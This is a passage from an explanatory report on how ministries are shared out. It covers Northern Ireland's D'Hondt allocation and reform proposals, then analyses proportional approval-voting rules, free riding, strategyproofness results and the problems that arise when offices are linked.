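The Ulster Unionists and Sinn Féin tied for the fifth turn. The Ulster Unionists had nine seats and no ministry. Sinn Féin had 27 seats, which also counted as nine because its total was divided by three once it held two ministries. The Act breaks ties by using first-preference votes in place of seats. The Ulster Unionists had 11.2% of the vote and Sinn Féin had 29.0%, or 9.7% after dividing by three, so the Ulster Unionists chose first. The nationalist SDLP, with eight seats, just missed the last ministry and went into opposition.

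Justice is the exception because it needs a cross-community vote. The Assembly filled it before the other seven ministries, electing Naomi Long of Alliance with a majority of members that included majorities of both nationalists and unionists. That ministry counted against Alliance in the formula. If it had not, Alliance's 17 seats would have given the party the third turn instead of the seventh, though still only one of the seven ministries.

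McCaffrey (2025), in *Assembly & Executive reform*, lists proposals that would change these details. One would fill the justice ministry by the D'Hondt method too. With the 2022 seat totals, every party would have had the same number of ministers, but Alliance would have chosen earlier. Another would count the posts of First Minister and deputy First Minister, held by Sinn Féin and the DUP, in the D'Hondt allocation. That would have moved one ministry from Sinn Féin to the SDLP.

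Letting parties take turns choosing offices largely solves the problem of unequal offices. Nobody has to set official weights, because each party takes the open post it values most. In 2024 the two largest parties passed over health four times, although it accounts for about half of the Executive's day-to-day budget, so budget size would have been a poor guide to their preferences. A party can also respond to the others' choices. Gould (2024), in *Stormont*, reports that people had expected the DUP to take finance first. When it took education instead, Sinn Féin asked for a break and then chose finance.

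But parties make these choices, and their voters may have wanted different ones. Belfast Media's *Tectonic plates shift at Stormont as Michelle O'Neill takes First Minister position* (2024) quotes Irish-language campaigners who had expected Sinn Féin to take education or communities, the departments that matter most for the language, but both went to the DUP.

Voters don't choose the person either. A party officer names each minister and can dismiss them, and when a minister leaves, the same party normally names the successor. A Sinn Féin voter who would like an Alliance health minister has no way to express that preference. An approval ballot records this support, and under a joint count it can help elect a minister, as when Green voters helped elect an Orange transport minister.

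### Can such a government act together?

Critics say the system produces ministers who do not act as a collective government. In evidence in the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *The effectiveness of the institutions of the Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* (2023), Sean Haughey, a lecturer at the University of Liverpool, linked the D'Hondt method to ministers who run their departments as silos. The First Ministers have no authority over these ministers. In January 2026, the think tank Pivotal found parties and ministers acting "individually rather than collectively", with no published plan for reorganising the hospitals, according to The Irish Times' *Fading trust hitting Stormont's ability to deliver, report says* (2026). The Irish Times reported that by September the Executive had not agreed a budget, a failure that Pivotal called catastrophic for public services.

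The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland's "government in name only" is failing to deliver* adds that the dominant parties don't seem to face consequences for poor results. This is a practical version of Schumpeter's objection. If every large party is entitled to ministries, voters cannot easily throw a government out.

It is harder to say how much of this the D'Hondt method causes. Slugger O'Toole's *Improving government in Northern Ireland* (2026) notes that there was no devolved government for five of the previous nine years, because first Sinn Féin and then the DUP withdrew. But they could bring the system down because the First Minister and deputy First Minister must hold office together. When a party declines an ordinary ministry, the turn passes to the next party. Earlier Executives used the same method, and Pivotal said they had successful periods, which it put down to leadership,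 trust and a shared commitment.

McCrudden, McGarry and colleagues, in *Why Northern Ireland's Institutions Need Stability*, defend Northern Ireland's arrangements, including the D'Hondt rule, against their critics. Cochrane (2021) compares these arrangements with Belgium's, where Dutch and French speakers have seven ministers each although the population divides roughly 60 to 40. A majority gives up fewer ministries under proportional sharing than under equal numbers. Cochrane also singles out Northern Ireland for forming its government automatically, which avoids the long negotiations that a voluntary coalition can need.

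Recent proposals keep power-sharing but try to weaken the vetoes. Sinn Féin would let smaller parties replace larger ones that stay out (Emerson, *Sinn Féin's plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they're being ignored*, 2026). The SDLP's plan of November 2026 includes a similar change. It would also tie the formation of the Executive to an agreed programme and give ministers a legal duty to work together (4ni, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026). In the longer term the party would consider voluntary coalitions, which could leave a large party out.

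The public seems to object more to how the system works than to power-sharing itself. agendaNi's *Support for Assembly reform widespread* reports that a February 2026 paper for an Assembly committee found power-sharing was still the most popular model among nationalists, unionists and people who are neither. The paper also found "near universal dissatisfaction" with how the institutions operate, and most of those surveyed wanted change.

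## What if voters act strategically or the offices depend on one another?

Joint counting assumes that voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and that their opinion of a health minister does not depend on who runs finance. If either assumption fails, the proportional guarantees still hold for the ballots, but the ballots no longer accurately show what the voters want.

### Why separate counts reward honest ballots

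Suppose a voter simply likes or dislikes each candidate and wants as many liked winners as possible. When each office is counted separately, approving a health candidate affects only the health result, and only in that candidate's favor. Leaving off a liked candidate can only help someone else beat that candidate, and marking a disliked candidate can only help that candidate win. The honest ballot is therefore best however the others vote, a property called strategyproofness. Borodin and Lueger (2026) note in *Online Temporal Voting* that separate approval counts have this property. The argument fails for a voter who likes two Greens for health but prefers one, because approving the second may defeat the favorite.

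Under joint counting, approving a candidate helps them win, but if they do win, the ballot counts for less in the remaining offices. If the candidate would have won anyway, the voter loses some weight and gains nothing. Leaving a sure winner off the ballot to keep that weight is called free riding.

### Free riding under GreedyPAV

Suppose 55 Green and 45 Orange voters fill four offices. Everybody likes the same candidate for health, and the two blocs disagree about education, finance and justice. If all the ballots are honest, the count goes like this:

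| Round | Weight of a Green ballot | Weight of an Orange ballot | Highest Green total | Highest Orange total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | 45 | Shared candidate, 100 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 27.5 | 22.5 | Green |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 18.3 | 22.5 | Orange |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 18.3 | 15 | Green |

Orange wins one of the three contested offices. Now suppose 44 of the 45 Orange voters leave the shared candidate off their ballots.

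| Round | Weight of a Green ballot | Weight of the 44 Orange ballots | Highest Green total | Highest Orange total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | 45 | Shared candidate, 56 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 27.5 | 44.5 | Orange |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 27.5 | 22.3 | Green |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 18.3 | 22.3 | Orange |

The shared candidate still wins, and Orange now takes two of the three contested offices. The 45 Orange voters like three of the four winners, while the 55 Green voters like only two. This outcome still satisfies extended justified representation (EJR), which entitles 55% of the voters to two offices out of four.

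The trick works if between 21 and 44 Orange voters take part. With 20, the last office is tied. If all 45 take part, the shared candidate ties each Green candidate at 55 approvals, and the outcome depends on how officials break ties. A single free rider almost never changes the result, so the danger comes from organized groups, such as a party that tells its supporters what to leave blank.

Green voters can do the same. If only two of them also stop approving the shared candidate, that candidate falls to 54 approvals, and a Green candidate wins the first round with 55. Orange wins the second round with 45, and Green wins the third with 27.5 to the shared candidate's 27. Health is then filled last, when winning an office no longer reduces anyone's weight, and Green again has two of the three contested offices.

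This strategy is harder to counter under full PAV, because all 45 Orange voters can drop the shared candidate without risking a tie. The PAV score is then 150 if Orange gets two contested offices and 145.8 if it gets one. At least 26 Green voters would have to retaliate to restore the result of honest voting.

If too many people free ride, they can lose the candidate they all wanted. Suppose 20 Green voters also like a second candidate for health, and 44 Orange and 50 Green voters leave the shared candidate off, each assuming that others will provide the votes. The contested offices still split two to one in Green's favor, as they did when everyone was honest. For health, the second candidate has 20/3, or 6.7, and the shared candidate has only 5/3 + 1/2, or 2.2. The second candidate therefore wins, and 80 voters lose a minister they liked without gaining anything in return.

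### When free riding backfires

Free riding is nearly unavoidable once a rule takes into account what voters have already won. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study two large families of rules. Thiele rules, which include PAV, weight each voter's successive wins. The other family ranks voters from least to most satisfied and weights them by their place in that order. Counting each office separately belongs to both families and is the only rule in either that free riders cannot exploit. This holds whether the rules choose all the winners at once or fill one office at a time.

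Under PAV, a voter can gain by not approving a candidate they like, even with only two offices and four voters. Suppose all four voters like candidate a for the first office, but two like one candidate for the second office and two like another, with a tie going to the first pair's candidate. If one voter in the second pair doesn't approve a, then a still wins by three votes to none. That voter's ballot keeps its full weight for the second office, so the second pair's candidate wins it by 1.5 to 1.

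However, a free rider can also end up worse off under any of the step-by-step Thiele rules except separate counting. Lackner and colleagues prove this for rules that fill the offices in a fixed order. The same thing can happen under GreedyPAV, where the totals decide the order. In this example, 30 voters all like the same health candidate and otherwise vote as follows:

| Voters | Education | Finance | Justice |
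|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| 5 | Orange | Orange | blank |
| 5 | Orange | blank | Orange |
| 8 | Green | Green | blank |
| 8 | Green | blank | Green |

If everyone votes honestly, the shared candidate wins health, and every ballot then counts as half a vote. Green wins education by 8 to 7, so each of the 16 Green ballots then counts as a third of a vote. Orange then wins finance by 4.5 to 2.7 and justice by 3.8 to 2.7. The four voters in the first row like three of the four winners.

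If those four leave the health candidate off their ballots, their extra weight gives Orange the next office, education, by 9 to 8. But that win lowers the weight of their allies' ballots, while the Green ballots stay at one half. The four voters then lose the following two offices, finance and justice, to Green by 4 to 3.7 each, and they like only two of the winners.

Lackner and colleagues estimated how often free riding leaves a voter worse off by simulating 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. They placed voters and candidates at random in a square, and each voter approved the nearest candidate and any other that was nearly as close. Among the free rides that changed a voter's result under step-by-step PAV, an average of 3.7% made it worse. Voters who gain in about 96 of every 100 such cases have little reason not to free ride, though Lackner and colleagues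 call the risk considerable. Under a step-by-step rule that always puts the least satisfied voters first, 17.2% of the free rides that changed a voter's result made it worse.

Lackner and colleagues also prove that free riding can be hard to plan. Under full PAV, it is NP-hard to tell whether a voter can abandon a winner without changing that winner's office. Under step-by-step PAV, it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter can gain by free riding at all. These are worst-case results, and they accept that modern software can often solve such problems. With two blocs and five offices, a party with a good poll could do the arithmetic by hand. Uncertainty about the other voters is a better protection against free riding, since two Green free riders were enough to cancel the effect of 44 Orange ones.

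### Can a proportional rule be strategyproof?

*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) proves that no committee rule can meet three mild conditions together when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats.

- Proportionality: when the ballots divide the voters into separate parties, a candidate who is the sole choice of at least n/k voters wins a seat.
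- Strategyproofness: no voter can, by leaving approved candidates off the ballot, keep all the approved winners and gain another.
- Weak efficiency: nobody wins a seat without any approvals, as long as enough other candidates have some.

A computer search found the core of the proof, which is short enough to check by hand. Three voters fill three seats from candidates a, b, c and d, and their ballots are ab, c and d. Proportionality requires c and d to win, and the third seat goes to a or b, say a. Suppose the second voter now approves a as well as c. Candidates a, c and d must still win, or that voter could gain by dropping a. If the first voter then approves only b, proportionality requires b and d to win. The third seat must go to c, because if a won it, the first voter would have gained by changing the ballot ab to b. More steps of this kind lead back to the ballots ab, c and d, with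 a result that contradicts the first.

The condition on the number of voters matters because the computer found rules that satisfy both proportionality and strategyproofness for some small electorates. Under a slightly stronger version of proportionality, which protects any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters, no rule satisfies both once there are at least k² voters.

The proof does not carry over directly to separate offices because it assumes that any three of the four candidates can win together, and two candidates for the health office cannot both win. Borodin and Lueger, whose model has one winner per round, think the same conflict probably exists in that setting but say nobody has proved it. They know of no rule for it that is both strategyproof and proportional in a non-trivial sense.

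They do show that under Phragmén's rule and the Method of Equal Shares, a voter who lies in one round never gains in that round. This helps a group that votes week by week and cares mostly about the present, but it does little for an election of ministers, where free riders can gain in the offices filled later. They also show that under a rule called Serial Dictator, voters never gain by lying, and a group's shortfall from what proportional justified representation (PJR) requires does not grow with the number of rounds. A fixed shortfall hardly matters over thousands of rounds, but with five offices it can exceed everything a group is owed.

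Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, ask instead how much a free rider needs to know. They consider a cautious voter, who leaves a candidate they support off their ballot only if this can never hurt them and might help. When n voters elect a k-seat committee using PAV, knowing the ballots of n/k other voters can be enough, because that many supporters already guarantee the dropped candidate a seat. With 100 voters and five seats, knowing 20 ballots can be enough, but a voter who knows 15 or fewer cannot free ride safely.

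The 20-ballot figure doesn't hold for separate offices, because a health candidate with 20 known votes can still lose if the other 80 voters approve only a rival for that office. A free rider therefore needs to know more about how others will vote, though an opinion poll may be enough in practice.

Sinay and Gonen also propose a family of rules that makes free riding riskier by giving up some proportionality. A voter's j-th winner counts d/(j + d − 1), where the designer chooses d. Setting d to 1 gives PAV, and the rule approaches a simple count of approvals as d grows. The table gives their bounds for 100 voters and a committee of five. The last column shows what the outcome would be under the same weights in the election with 62 Green and 38 Orange voters and five ministries.

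| d | Value of first, second and third winner | Free riding is never safe with this many known ballots or fewer | Group guaranteed a representative | Ministries for Green and Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 15 | 20 | 3 and 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 24 | 40 | 3 and 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 29 | 60 | 4 and 1 |
| 7 | 1, 7/8, 7/9 | 37 | none | 5 and 0 |

With d set to 2, the 38 Orange voters lose their guarantee but still win two ministries, the second by 25.3 to 24.8. With d set to 7, they win none. As d increases, protection against free riding rises slowly and can never exceed about half the electorate, while the guarantee for minorities disappears quickly. A value much above 2 is therefore a poor choice for an election meant to prevent sweeps.

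### Winning combinations that nobody chose

Honest voters can also get a government that none of them wanted. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose.

| Voter | Health | Education | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Green | Orange |
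| 2 | Green | Orange | Green |
| 3 | Orange | Green | Green |

Green wins every office by 2 to 1, although every voter chose a mixed cabinet. Unlike in Anscombe's paradox, every voter gets the party they voted for in two of the three offices. The surprise is that no one voted for the all-Green cabinet as a whole.

Real ballots show the same pattern. In an undated version of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examine about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters decided 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No ballot matched the county's result on all 28, which is unsurprising with 268 million possible combinations. Stronger evidence comes from three related propositions on environmental bonds. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, although fewer than 6% of them chose that combination. About 26% voted for all three and 25% against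 all three.

Joint counting does not prevent this in the three-voter example. GreedyPAV elects a Green to health, and Green then wins education by 1.5 to 0.5 and finance by 1 to 0.33. Full PAV also elects three Greens, because each voter approves two of them. Judged by the ballots alone, three Greens is the best and most even result available.

Joint counting does help when the paradox involves a minority bloc that loses every office. In another of their examples, 11 voters fill four offices. Eight voters each choose three Greens and one Orange, with two of them choosing Orange for each office. The other three choose Orange for all four. Separate counts elect four Greens, by 6 to 5 each time, though nobody voted for that cabinet. GreedyPAV gives one office to Orange however officials break the ties, and two voters chose the resulting cabinet.

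Whether an unchosen combination matters depends on what voters care about. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) applies the three-voter pattern to the election of a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, and supposes that each voter cares most about the one office where they disagree with the other two. All three voters would then prefer the team made up entirely of losing candidates, because it gives each of them their choice for the office they care about most. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that with three or more offices, any rule that fills each office using only voters' preferences for that office can elect a team that everyone likes less than some other team, unless the rule lets one voter decide everything. GreedyPAV considers the offices jointly, but it still elects the majority winners from these ballots, because approvals do not record which office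 matters most to each voter.

In their example, each voter still has a fixed favorite for each office. Sometimes voters have no fixed favorite, as when someone likes a candidate for sheriff only if a particular judge is there to restrain the sheriff. Lackner and Skowron point out that a voter cannot use approval ballots to indicate that some candidates would work well together or that two should never serve together.

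Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote directly for combinations, approving as many as they like. This can resolve the paradox and is manageable for a few linked propositions. For the five ministries, however, the most popular combination would be the Green slate, so the 62 Green voters would again win every ministry.

Conditional ballots are a compromise in which each voter indicates which offices affect their opinion of which others, then gives separate approvals for each case (*On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule*, 2024). A voter might approve only the Orange candidate for finance if a Green wins health, and both finance candidates otherwise. If a voter's opinion about finance depends on two other offices with four candidates each, the voter has 16 cases to consider. Brill and co-authors (2023) studied proportional counting with such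 ballots and recovered guarantees only when they restricted how the issues could depend on one another.

### One person standing for two offices

The model of separate offices, which Lashover and colleagues also use, gives each office its own candidates. In practice, a popular politician might stand for both health and finance, though nobody can hold two posts.

If candidates can stand for several offices but hold only one, the exchange property behind PAV's guarantee can fail. Suppose Ana stands for health and finance, and Ben only for health. The rules allow Ana to win health alone, and they also allow the larger set in which Ben wins health and Ana wins finance. Neither appointment in the larger set can be added to the smaller one, because adding Ben would give health two ministers and adding Ana for finance would give her two posts. The constraints therefore no longer form a matroid.

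The guarantee can then fail badly. Suppose Ana can hold only one office, 55 voters approve only Ana for health, and 45 approve Ben for health and Ana for finance. Nobody approves Cy. If Ana gets health and Cy gets finance, the PAV score is 55. If Ben gets health and Ana gets finance, each of the 45 voters approves two winners, and the score is 45 × 1.5 = 67.5. PAV therefore chooses the second cabinet, although the majority of 55 voters approves neither appointment.

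This violates the basic version of EJR that Masařík and colleagues define. Under that definition, a group deserves a winner unless the other voters have at least as strong a claim, in proportion to their numbers, to candidates who would block that winner. Forty-five voters do not have as strong a claim to one office as 55 do. The proof that PAV satisfies EJR fails here because electing the group's candidate removes two winners instead of one, which adds 55 points but loses 67.5.

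GreedyPAV would elect Ana to health with 55 approvals and then remove her from the finance list. That gives the majority its minister, but the 45 other voters approve nobody. The easiest solution is to have each candidate choose one office before the election, as in the model.

### Laws that link the offices

A law that bars one party from holding both health and finance causes the same problem. It permits a set containing only a Green health minister, and also a set containing an Orange health minister and a Green finance minister. Neither minister in the second set can be added to the first, because the health post is already filled and a Green finance minister would give Green both offices.

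A law that requires one party to hold both of two offices can make a proportional result impossible under any voting rule. Suppose a governor and lieutenant governor must run on a single ticket, and 50 voters support each of two parties. Proportionality would give each half of the electorate one office, but every permitted result gives one party both. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) starts from a two-voter example with this structure.

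One response is to limit which groups have a valid complaint. A group must agree on a set of offices it has lost, and switching those offices to its candidates must produce a permitted result. In the strictest version, the group must also be large enough to deserve at least as many offices as it would switch. On the two-office ticket, the losing half deserves one office but would have to take two, so it has no valid complaint. If two unlinked offices are added and one side wins all four, the other half deserves two and can switch two, so its complaint is valid.

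Even with this adjustment, Chingoma and colleagues find that a result without valid complaints is certain to exist only for restricted kinds of constraints. For a broader class, they adapt the Method of Equal Shares and a related auction method, MeCorA, to get approximate versions of the guarantees.

Checking for complaints is practical when the law permits few results, because the method compares each permitted result with every other. The 32 cabinets in the five-ministry example require at most 992 ordered comparisons. The 12 ministries in the Israeli survey would require about 280 trillion.
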